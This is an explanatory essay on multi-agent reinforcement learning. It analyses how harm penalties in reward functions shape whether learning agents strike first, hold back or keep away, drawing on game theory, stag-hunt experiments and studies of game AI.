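# Large penalties for being harmed and learned first strikes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

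## The question and the terms it needs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs, called agents, in one shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Designers write the scoring rule, and many subtract a large number from an agent's score whenever another agent attacks it. This penalty gives the agent good reason to avoid being attacked. It is less obvious whether the penalty also teaches the agent to attack first when it cannot tell what another agent intends.

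Suppose two agents gather food on a grid, where each piece is worth 1 point. Each agent also has a beam that disables the other. Firing earns nothing, but an agent that is hit loses 50 points. The first agent approaches the second. It may be heading for the food behind the second agent, or it may be lining up a shot. The second agent can fire, retreat, or keep eating, but if it keeps eating, it risks losing the 50 points. What does each agent learn to do?

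The 50-point penalty has a precedent in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which describes two games where five agents collect apples for 1 point each and carry a "fining beam". A successful shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. The beam was meant for punishing free riders, but the rules don't restrict it to that use.

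A co-player is another agent in the same environment, and it may also be learning. The harm penalty, written L, is the amount of reward an agent loses when a co-player attacks, eliminates or exploits it.

### How the agents learn

At every step an agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, often with some randomness. Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return, the average total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

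$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now counts for about as much as a reward of 0.37 received now.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return that follows from taking action a after observing o. After each step it nudges the estimate towards what actually happened:

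$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right]$$

The learning rate η sets how much each outcome changes the estimate. At η = 0.1, a single 50-point loss lowers the estimate for the preceding action by 5 points. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to learn what the alternatives are worth.

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and called it a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning.

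So an independent learner has no built-in idea of what a co-player intends. An approaching co-player is a pattern in its field of view, and its estimate for waiting is roughly an average over what followed that pattern during training. The estimates therefore depend on what the other agents did, even where the learner never observed their actions directly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about independent Q-learning. If one approach in ten ended with a hit, waiting loses an average of 5 points in the food-gathering case. A co-player is ambiguous if its hostile and harmless approaches look the same to the learner.

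That one in ten does not stay fixed, because the co-player is learning too. This is called non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment changes as the other agents change their policies. If one agent starts firing at anything that comes near, close encounters become worse for the other, which may respond by firing sooner or keeping its distance.

### Four ways a reward can record harm

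The simplest penalty for being harmed is an explicit negative reward, like the 50-point fine, though it can be smaller. In Coins, one of the games in the test collection *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a player who picks up a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) introduces a "Civilization Game" in which agents farm squares of land. When one agent invades another, the invader gains 10 points and the victim loses 25.

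Harm can also take the form of time out of play. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* version of Clean Up, being hit by a beam removes a player for 50 steps. The reward function subtracts nothing, but the player earns nothing while it is out. With γ at 0.99, an agent that would have collected an apple every other step forgoes about 20 points of discounted reward.

Permanent elimination goes further and takes away all later reward. In the Territory games of the first edition, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a player zapped out by a rival never returns. For the same apple-every-other-step agent in a long game, the loss is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99), or 50 points. That equals the explicit fine, though the rules contain no negative reward. The loss is smaller if the agent gives less weight to future reward. With γ at 0.9 instead of 0.99, elimination takes away only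 5 points, while an immediate 50-point fine is unaffected.

The last form is a poor payoff from exploitation, which requires no weapon. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning means leaving the orchard. An agent that cleans while everyone else eats earns very little. Its loss is the difference between that and what it would have earned if the others had shared the work.

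Searching the reward function for large negative numbers would therefore find only explicit penalties. Time out of play, elimination and exploitation can all be severe penalties even in a game with no negative rewards.

### Fear and greed

To compare such games, researchers reduce each encounter to four payoffs. Each of two agents either holds back or attacks ("cooperates" or "defects" in the general literature). An agent gets R (reward) when both hold back, T (temptation) when it alone attacks, P (punishment) when both attack, and S (sucker) when only the other attacks.

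Two differences between these payoffs do most of the work. Fear is P − S, what attacking saves an agent if the other attacks. Greed is T − R, what attacking gains it if the other holds back. Both are subtractions, and neither implies that an agent feels anything. Following earlier work, Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when R is greater than both P and S, when 2R is greater than T + S, and when fear or greed (or both) is positive. They illustrate the possibilities with three classic games. The games are symmetric, so one agent's payoffs are enough:

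| Game | R | T | P | S | Fear (P − S) | Greed (T − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, an agent does best to hold back if it is sure the other will too. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other might attack. In Chicken, an agent does best to attack if the other will give way, but if both attack, both get the worst result in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking is the better choice no matter what the other agent does.

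The harm penalty lowers S, and sometimes P as well. Suppose a designer changes the Stag Hunt so that an agent loses 10 points if it holds back while the other attacks. S drops from 0 to −10, fear rises from 1 to 11, and greed stays the same. If the designer also charges both agents 10 points whenever both attack, P drops by 10 and fear returns to 1. A larger penalty therefore increases fear only to the extent that the agent could avoid the penalty by attacking. Fear and greed together determine the strike threshold, the probability of attack above which striking first has the higher expected reward.

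Agents on a grid move about, aim, miss and run away over hundreds of steps, so attacking is not a single choice with a single payoff. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat holding back and attacking as whole policies, and take R, T, P and S to be the long-run returns from pairing two such policies. A game whose returns satisfy the conditions above is a sequential social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues extend the idea to larger groups. In their version, fear is present if defecting yields more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed is present if it yields more when most others cooperate.

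### Preemption, opportunism and retaliation

A first strike is an attack on a co-player that has not attacked. It is preemptive if its purpose is to avoid the co-player's attack, and opportunistic if its purpose is to gain something from the attack itself.

The clearest example of preemption comes from an experiment on people. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, describe a "preemptive strike game" they had introduced a few years earlier. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, makes the other person lose 1,000 yen and disables the other's button. If nobody presses, both keep everything. Pressing when the other person doesn't leaves a player with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500, so greed is −100. Fear is large, because if both press and are equally quick, each averages 950 yen, against 500 for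 someone who doesn't press while the other does. Negative greed combined with large fear makes the game a Stag Hunt.

About half of the participants pressed when both people had a working button, but only 1 in 26 did when the other person had none, which suggests that most of the pressing in the two-sided game was preemptive. The difference may be smaller than this. In a later repeat, *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57% pressed when both people could and 32% when only they could, so it seems that some people will pay to hurt a stranger who poses no threat.

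The standard example of an opportunistic attack is tagging in Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues. Tagging a rival earns no direct reward, but it lets the tagger collect apples alone for a while.

Retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, so it is not a first strike. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes scripted players for Coins that retaliate. One of them, a "harsh" reciprocator, picks up only coins of its own colour until its partner takes a single coin of the wrong colour. It then takes every coin it can reach for the next 100 steps.

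These can all look alike on screen, because in each case an agent turns and fires. An independent learner also stores no motive, only an estimate that firing is worth more than not firing. Calling a trained agent's strike preemptive therefore has to be a claim about what keeps the behaviour going. The test, as in the button experiment, is to remove the co-player's ability to attack, continue training, and see whether the first strikes die out.

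### Three answers, and an experiment nobody seems to have run

Research offers three answers to what a large harm penalty should do to the two food gatherers. The first is that they learn to strike first, because disabling the co-player removes the threat of a very large loss. Long takes this reasoning from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people who distrust their neighbours do best to invade first. The second is that they learn to keep away, because distance avoids the same loss without a fight. The third is that aggression comes from what an attacker stands to gain, and the penalty for the victim matters much less. These answers come from separate groups of researchers who mostly do not address each other's work.

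A direct test would hold the gain from attacking fixed, have hostile and harmless co-players approach in the same way, raise L step by step, and count first strikes. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

Some studies come close. Long's game has an explicit penalty and real fear, but he ran it with only one pair of values, 10 points for invading and 25 for suffering an invasion, and left varying them to future work. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) did vary the damage, halving the strength of an attack that had killed instantly, and attacks per agent fell considerably. However, a weaker attack is less useful to the attacker as well as less harmful to the victim, and the researchers attributed the drop to its lower usefulness.

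A remark in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) bears more directly on the penalty. With an initial penalty of 400 points for getting shot, the agent hid behind mountains instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty to 200 produced what the paper calls a more balanced policy. This is an aside about tuning a shooting game, though, and the opponent was a known enemy.

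The human evidence has a similar gap. When Mifune and colleagues reran the button game with the damage reduced from 1,000 yen to 500, 19% of people pressed the button, compared with 50% and 30% in the two earlier studies. They suspect that the smaller loss made people less afraid. But they had also reduced the starting sum from 1,500 yen to 1,000, and the figures come from separate experiments, so they call for an experiment that varies the damage within a single design.

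## The case that large penalties teach agents to strike first

An agent may do better to attack even if attacking gains it nothing, because waiting could leave it worse off, which is why agents might learn to strike first. The payoffs R, T, P and S determine how likely the other agent must be to attack before striking first is worthwhile, and how far a larger penalty lowers that probability.

### When striking first pays

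Let q be the probability that the co-player is about to attack. If the agent holds back, it gets R from a harmless co-player and S from a hostile one, so its expected reward is (1 − q)R + qS. If it strikes, its expected reward is (1 − q)T + qP. Striking is therefore better when

$$q(P-S) > (1-q)(R-T)$$

The left side is fear, multiplied by the chance that the co-player is hostile. The right side is what the agent gives up by striking a harmless co-player, multiplied by the chance that it is harmless. When T is below R and fear is positive, rearranging gives the strike threshold:

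$$q^* = \frac{R-T}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

When T is above R, an agent gains by attacking even a co-player that is certainly harmless. Such an attack would be opportunism, so the case for preemption concerns games where T is below R.

Take the two food gatherers again. A peaceful encounter is worth 1 point, the piece of food. An agent that stops to fire at a harmless co-player misses the food and gets 0. An agent that waits while a hostile co-player fires loses L. Firing at the hostile co-player may not prevent this, because the shot can miss or both can fire at once. The residual harm σ is the share of the penalty that the agent still expects after striking. So R = 1, T = 0, S = −L and P = −σL, which gives

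$$q^* = \frac{1}{1+(1-\sigma)L}$$

| Residual harm after striking | L = 1 | L = 9 | L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| σ = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| σ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a strike always works and the penalty is 1, the agent should strike only if an attack is more likely than not. With a penalty of 99, a 1% chance of attack is enough to justify striking.

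The button experiment by Mifune and colleagues is in the middle of the table. In units of the 100-yen fee, it has L = 9 and σ = 0.5. A player who cared only about money should have pressed if the other person had more than an 18% chance of pressing. About half the participants pressed, so pressing was the better choice for those who didn't, too.

An independent learner's estimate for each action moves towards that action's average reward, which for the food gatherers is (1 − q) − qL for holding back and −qσL for striking. Striking has the higher average once more than a fraction q* of approaches are hostile. If the learner tries both actions often enough, it therefore switches at the same point as an agent that calculates q*, without calculating q* itself.

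### Only preventable harm counts

The formula always multiplies the penalty L by 1 − σ, the share of the harm that striking prevents. A penalty of 99 with σ at 0.9 therefore gives almost the same threshold as a penalty of 9 with σ at 0.

The amount of harm that firing prevents can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose the penalty is 50 points and one approach in ten is hostile. If firing always disables the co-player, q* is about 0.02, which is below the 0.1 chance of hostility, so the agent learns to fire. If firing prevents only a tenth of the harm, q* rises to about 0.17 and the agent learns to hold back, even though the penalty and the ambiguity are the same.

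At σ = 1 the penalty has no effect, because a hostile co-player does the same damage whether or not the agent attacks. Long's Civilization Game is close to this case, because the victim of an invasion can still invade on its next turn. Leaving aside income from farming, R is 0, T is 10, P is −15 and S is −25. Fear (P − S) is therefore 10, but all of it comes from the 10-point bonus for invading, because the 25-point penalty is part of both P and S and cancels out.

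Long trained four Q-learners on a 4-by-4 board, and they kept invading one another. This resembles Hobbes's state of war, but it is weak evidence that fear of invasion drove the agents to invade. Invading earned reward in itself, and a penalty of 250 would not have made it protect them any better. The agents also scored barely better than random agents, so they may not have learned much.

Firing at a hostile co-player can also provoke more harm than waiting would have brought. In that case, σ is above 1 and fear is negative. The agent then does better to hold back regardless of what the co-player intends, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to do so.

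Even a harmless co-player may hit back if struck. Suppose this reduces the striker's payoff by an average of 20% of the harm penalty, so that T is −0.2L instead of 0. With σ at 0, the thresholds for penalties of 1, 9 and 99 become 0.55, 0.24 and 0.17, and the threshold stays above one in six however large the penalty.

Nuclear deterrence relies on this kind of effect. A remark in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike at

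$$V^* = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. With π at 0.9 and I at 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from about 2 to about 12. Waiting carries no risk in this formula, so more destructive weapons can only discourage a strike. In multi-agent training, a harm penalty gives agents reasons both for and against striking first, because they can also be harmed while waiting.

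In the bargaining model of *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if moving first brings a large advantage and the losses from conflict are small. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more likely to back down.

### Two learners that can each strike

When the co-player is also learning, q changes during training, partly in response to what the agent does. With L = 9 and σ = 0, both agents have a threshold of 0.10. If each strikes in 5% of encounters, both earn more by holding back, so both learn to stop striking. At 15%, both earn more by striking, so each strikes more often, which makes holding back even worse for the other.

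Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, and which one the agents reach depends on their starting policies. The set of starting policies that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains the basins with a simple model of belief. Each agent starts with an estimate of how likely its partner is to cooperate. It takes the better action given that estimate, then updates the estimate after seeing what its partner did. Cooperating is better when the estimate is above a critical value p*, which equals 1 − q*. If both agents start above p*, they cooperate, their estimates rise, and cooperation lasts. If both start below p*, they end up at the safe outcome. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the learning rule.

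A harm penalty raises p*, so each agent needs more confidence in the other before it holds back. If starting beliefs are uniformly random, the chance that both agents start above p* is (q*)². With σ at 0, that chance is 25% for a penalty of 1, 1% for a penalty of 9, and 0.01% for a penalty of 99. The chance that both start below p* rises from 25% to 81% and then 98%. If one agent had a penalty of 9 and the other only 1, the chance that both start above their critical values would be 5% instead of the 1% when both have a penalty of 9.

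When q* is below 0.5, the safe outcome has the larger basin, and game theorists call it risk-dominant. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite results from evolutionary game theory in which large populations with rare mutations settle on the risk-dominant outcome, even though the other outcome gives everyone a higher payoff.

Policy-gradient methods do without beliefs. They change the probability of each action directly, in whichever direction raises expected reward. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often such methods find the better outcome of a Stag Hunt. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities with which the two agents hold back. The slope of agent 1's expected reward as θ₁ increases is

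$$\theta_2(R-T)-(1-\theta_2)(P-S)$$

This is positive only if θ₂ is above 1 − q*. So agent 1 learns to hold back more often only if agent 2 already does so often enough, and vice versa. If both probabilities start below 1 − q*, both fall until neither agent ever holds back.

Their Theorem 1 uses the ratio ε = (R − T)/(P − S) and covers values of ε between 0 and 1. In these terms, 1 − q* is 1/(1 + ε). Reaching the better outcome requires at least one agent to start above that value. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, the chance of reaching the better outcome is therefore at most

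$$\frac{\epsilon(2+\epsilon)}{(1+\epsilon)^2}$$

This bound is loose because it includes every start in which only one agent is above the critical value, and many of those starts still fail. For small gradient steps of equal size, the slopes above imply that the pair succeeds only if the average of θ₁ and θ₂ is above 1 − q*. When q* is below 0.5, a fraction 2(q*)² of all starts meet this condition.

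Tang and colleagues used payoffs of 4 for R, 3 for T and 1 for P, with four values of S. For these the figures work out as follows:

| S | Strike threshold q* | Upper bound from Theorem 1 | Share of starts that succeed with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.143 | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 0.045 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.019 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.010 | 2% | 0.02% |

### What happened in the matrix experiments

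Tang and colleagues also trained agents on these four games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The agents rarely reached the better outcome, and did so less often as S fell. This agrees with the theorem, but ten random seeds are too few to check the numbers in the table, because ten runs cannot distinguish a 4% chance of success from a 2% chance.

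Peysakhovich and Lerer ran a similar test. Two agents chose between hunting a stag and foraging. Hunting together paid 2 each, and foraging paid 1 whatever the partner did. They varied the payoff for hunting alone and trained pairs of policy-gradient learners from random starting policies. The payoff for hunting alone affected how often pairs learned to hunt together, and selfish pairs did poorly when it was low. (In another stag hunt, in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the more risk-averse learners settled on the safe outcome.)

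These games contain no attacks, but their results carry over to first strikes because the learning rule receives only the payoffs. Renaming "forage" to "fire" and "hunt" to "hold back" would leave every slope and update the same.

The payoffs also fit the food-gathering model exactly. Subtracting the same amount from all four payoffs leaves R − T and P − S unchanged. Subtracting 1 from Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoffs gives R = 1 and T = P = 0, which is the food-gathering game with σ = 0. Subtracting 3 from Tang and colleagues' payoffs gives penalties of 8, 23, 53 and 103. Since P stays fixed at −2, σ falls from 0.25 to about 0.02 as the penalty grows.

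Both experiments therefore cover only the top of the first table, where the safe action gives nearly complete protection. They support the claim that a large penalty undermines restraint in that case, but neither tests a strike that prevents only a tenth of the harm.

### When the safe action is an attack

An agent that stops cooperating in a stag hunt has learned to protect itself without attacking its partner. It forages and leaves the partner to face the stag alone. On a grid, too, keeping away from other agents may protect an agent as well as firing at them does.

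Another of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, Escalation, is closer to a first strike because the agent that leaves first escapes a penalty and inflicts it on its partner. Two agents move on a 5-by-5 grid where one square is lit. If they step on it together, each earns a point and a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent breaks the streak of joint steps, the game ends and the other loses points in proportion to the length of the streak.

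As Peysakhovich and Lerer raised the penalty in Escalation, selfish agents coordinated less and earned less. The same pattern appeared in a version of Pong where one player loses points when the other drops the ball. Leaving first earns an agent nothing extra, so greed does not explain the result. But an agent can also avoid the penalty in Escalation by never starting a streak, and low earnings alone do not show whether the agents learned to do that or to leave first.

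*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models the protective action as an attack. Two armed groups choose in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. Launching a surprise attack is better than fighting on equal terms, which is better than suffering a surprise attack.

If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as R is at least T, regardless of the harm to the victim. But if each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace, then peace between equally armed groups lasts only if R − T is greater than P − S, however small the inaccuracy. This means q* must be above 0.5. For the food gatherers, (1 − σ)L must be below 1.

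This theorem is about rational players, not learners, but it shows that a little uncertainty can make players attack out of fear, even when attacking a peaceful neighbour is worse for them than staying at peace. The horizon also matters, because R in the model is the value of permanent peace. At 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100 points, so it takes a much larger penalty to justify a strike that would end the peace for good.

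In the model, more destructive weapons make a surprise attack worse for the victim, which increases fear, but they also make war worse for the attacker, because some of the victim's weapons survive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that moderately destructive weapons may destabilise peace while extremely destructive ones usually deter attacks. The thresholds in the first table keep falling as L grows only because σ and T stay fixed.

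*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024) studies uncertainty about intentions. Kuusela and Roy simulated two civilisations, one of which was stronger but might soon fall behind. A civilisation lost 1 point if it was destroyed and 0.1 points if it attacked. The strike threshold would be 0.10 in a single encounter where a strike always works.

When the stronger civilisation knew that its rival also incurred a 0.1 penalty for attacking, it never struck first. When it thought there was a 50% chance that the rival could attack without penalty, it struck first in up to 23% of cases. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The agents planned by simulating the future instead of learning from training, and the penalty for being destroyed never changed.

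A simpler version of the stronger civilisation, which treated its rival's actions as random, did strike first, and it struck more often as it became more certain that the rival would overtake it. This result bears on independent learners because they also have no model of why a co-player would or would not attack.

### More actions, memory and starting policies

The threshold compares two actions, but an agent on a grid has thousands of possible policies. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that policies outside the two stable outcomes also affect what agents learn. In their game Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. How long plants stay young affects what nearly random agents earn early in training, and so which stable outcome they drift towards, even though it doesn't change the payoff of either outcome.

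Exploration can matter just as much. In a version of the grid stag hunt where the stag runs away, agents never learned to hunt it because they rarely stepped on it at the same moment by chance. The four payoffs therefore show which way a penalty pushes learning, but not how large the basins are in a grid game.

Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that memory, which lets an agent base its behaviour on what the co-player did before, does less to protect restraint in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Memory can make cooperation stable in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when it otherwise would not be, but in a Stag Hunt cooperation is already stable and the difficulty is reaching it.

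Tang and colleagues tested a ten-round Stag Hunt in which each agent saw both agents' previous moves. When the payoff for cooperating alone (S) was −50, both agents still learned to take the safe action in every round, for a combined score of 20. A pair trained without any such penalty scored about 75 out of a possible 80 in the same game, so the agents trained with the penalty did not learn the better policy available to them.

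Memory was more useful when training partners varied. After Tang and colleagues trained one agent against four kinds of partner, it cooperated in about 9 of 10 rounds with a partner that always cooperated and in fewer than 4 of 10 with one that never did, though the second figure varied widely.

Theorem 1 also assumes that all starting policies are equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. A network choosing between two actions usually begins near 50–50. From there, small gradient steps lead to mutual attack whenever q* is below 0.5, so for the food gatherers a fully preventable penalty of just over 1 point is enough to cause it. A grid game may start more favourably. An untrained agent with eight actions, only one of which fires, will fire in about one step in eight and usually miss, so the chance of being hit may begin well below even a small threshold.

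In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a Stag Hunt from 441 combinations of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of them. The share rose to 42.6% when each agent's updates accounted for how the agents' behaviour would change their later learning. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the range of starting policies that lead to restraint depends on the learning rule as well as on the penalty.

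### More than two agents

Extra co-players make an attack more likely, but they also make a single strike less useful. Suppose an agent with a penalty of 9 meets four co-players, each with a 3% chance of attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is about 11%, just above the threshold of 0.10 for a fully protective strike. But if all four are equally dangerous, disabling one leaves about three quarters of the harm (σ = 0.75). This raises the threshold to 0.31, so the agent does better not to strike.

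Agents that nobody has noticed can affect whether striking first is the better choice. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that wants to survive and has located another that is certain to keep attacking it. In one three-step example, striking gives 2.63 expected steps of survival, against 1.91 for doing nothing. An unnoticed third agent could change this by punishing the striker, or by eliminating the aggressor even if the first agent does nothing.

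Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that a third agent gets involved is at most 44.5%, or 3.9% when the agent looks two hundred steps ahead. Above that limit, the better choice depends on what the third agent would do. Dam shows that arguments for restraint face a similar limit if they make no assumptions about third parties.

A learner's estimates already reflect what third parties did during training, but designers leave out those effects if they try to predict behaviour in an environment with many agents from a payoff table for two.

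## The case that large penalties teach agents to keep away

An agent that cannot tell what a co-player intends can wait or shoot, but on a grid it can usually also walk away. Distance prevents many attacks without a fight, so a large penalty for being harmed might teach agents to avoid one another. Whether they learn this depends on how much harm keeping away prevents compared with striking, and on how much reward agents give up by doing it.

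### Adding a third action

Suppose a food gatherer can turn away from an approaching co-player and look for food elsewhere. This costs c in forgone reward, so the agent collects 1 − c points instead of 1. A hostile co-player may still chase it or hit it from a distance. The residual harm ρ is the share of the harm penalty that the agent still expects from a hostile co-player after keeping away, just as σ is the share it still expects after striking. If a fraction q of approaches are hostile, the expected rewards are:

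| Action | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Hold back | (1 − q) − qL |
| Strike | −qσL |
| Keep away | (1 − c) − qρL |

With a penalty of 50, one approach in ten hostile, σ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, holding back yields −4.1 points and striking yields −1.5. Keeping away yields 0, the best of the three, if it leaves 10% of the harm (ρ = 0.1). If it leaves 80%, it yields −3.5, and striking is better.

Each extra point of penalty lowers the expected reward by q for holding back, qσ for striking and qρ for keeping away. As the penalty L grows, the action with the least expected harm therefore eventually has the highest expected reward, however much food the agent gives up by taking it. The agent then keeps away if ρ is below σ and strikes if σ is below ρ.

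The penalty may have to be very large before this happens. With q, σ and c as above, the best action changes with L as follows:

| Residual harm after keeping away | Hold back | Keep away | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | L below 4.4 | L above 4.4 | never |
| ρ = 0.4 | L below 6.7 | L from 6.7 to 50 | L above 50 |
| ρ = 0.8 | L below 12.9 | never | L above 12.9 |

When ρ is 0.4, an agent that keeps its distance is slightly less protected than one that shoots, but it gives up less food. The agent therefore learns to keep away when the penalty is moderate and to shoot when it is larger. A designer who saw agents avoiding each other at a penalty of 20 could not assume that they would still do so at 100.

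The agent's best action depends in a similar way on the chance of hostility. With L at 50 and ρ at 0.4, the agent does best to hold back if fewer than 1.6% of approaches are hostile, to keep away if between 1.6% and 10% are, and to strike above that. If it could not leave, the threshold for striking would be 2.8%. The option of leaving raises the threshold because an agent loses only half a point by leaving a harmless co-player, compared with a whole point by striking one.

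### How well distance protects

ρ depends on the agents' speed, the range of their weapons, the cover on the map and whether attackers give chase. Designers do not write it into the reward function.

In the shooting game of *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, a penalty of 400 points for getting shot led the agent to hide behind mountains, which blocked bullets. The opponent had only three bullets and was scripted to shoot before moving until it ran out, so an agent that hid for long enough could outlast the danger. Hiding also let the opponent walk to the agent's base and win, but the penalty for losing was only 250 points. Halving the penalty for getting shot to 200 points, less than the penalty for losing, produced more balanced play.

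Keeping away works less well when opponents give chase. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fighter aircraft to escape, using a reward consisting only of penalties. An aircraft lost 2 points if an enemy shot it down, 2 if it shot down a teammate and 5 if it left the area. It could still fire at enemies, but hitting them earned nothing. Against scripted opponents, aircraft trained this way usually survived for most of the 300 steps. Against the best trained fighters they survived for less time, though teams of up to three still escaped without a loss in more than half of encounters.

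This comes close to testing fear without greed, because an aircraft gained only safety from shooting an enemy. The researchers describe the result as evasion, but an aircraft can also survive by shooting its pursuer, and survival rates alone do not show which it did.

Shooting was not a reliable defence in this simulator either. The same researchers trained aircraft to fight, and most of the remaining defeats came when two aircraft met head-on and fired at the same time, each equally likely to destroy the other. An agent that shoots at a co-player already taking aim may therefore still face a large σ.

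The learning process may also favour distance at first. An untrained agent rarely hits its target, so σ starts near 1, whereas moving away takes little skill. A large penalty could therefore teach the agent to retreat long before it can shoot well enough to protect itself. If its aim improves later, σ falls and striking may become the better choice, but an agent that always retreats gets little practice at shooting.

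### Agents with heavier penalties for their own losses

Game developers have often changed how much an agent's own losses count, usually to give computer-controlled players different styles. The clearest comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020), which trained agents to play a ball game on skates. The developers rewarded each team for carrying the ball past checkpoints and scoring. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty, and they varied only the size of that penalty.

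When the penalty for conceding points equalled the rival's reward for scoring them, the agents played cautiously and defended. They never attempted the goals worth several points, which require extra laps with the ball and give the other team more time to steal it. With half the penalty, they often attempted these goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score them very quickly but took longer to learn good defence. Larger penalties made the agents more cautious, although these penalties were for conceding points, not for being attacked.

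Penalties could also stop the agents from acting at all. Before the developers blocked unavailable actions, training with penalties was unstable and ended with agents that did nothing. Similarly, in the shooting game with the mountains, when the penalty for firing an empty gun was too high, the agent stopped shooting even when it had bullets. An agent can therefore avoid a whole type of behaviour because some instances of it led to a penalty.

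A commercial fighting game provides a larger difference in behaviour but a less clear cause. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three styles of fighter for Blade & Soul, in which two players try to reduce each other's health to zero within three minutes. All three styles earned 10 points for winning and lost 10 for losing. They differed in these settings:

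| Setting or result | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty per step for time | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average match length in seconds | 66.6 | 91.7 | 179.9 |

The defensive fighter's reward weighted losing a unit of health 1.5 times as heavily as taking one from the opponent (a 6:4 ratio), and its matches almost always ran to the 180-second limit. But it also received no penalty for waiting or standing far away, while the balanced fighter could lose up to 7.2 points to the time penalty over a full match, before discounting. The time and distance penalties clearly mattered, because the aggressive and balanced fighters had the same health weights and their matches still differed in length by 25 seconds. It is unknown how much the health weights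 contributed to the defensive fighter's long matches. The 6:4 ratio also changes two things, because it reduces the reward for hitting the opponent as well as increasing the penalty for taking damage.

The defensive fighter won 63.2% of its 1,000 matches against a fighter trained without any style, compared with 59.5% for the aggressive fighter. Against professional players, it won 5 of 10, while the aggressive fighter won 11 of 12, partly because people need breaks between exchanges and the aggressive fighter gave them none. In terms of the three-action comparison, how much an agent loses by keeping away depends on its co-player.

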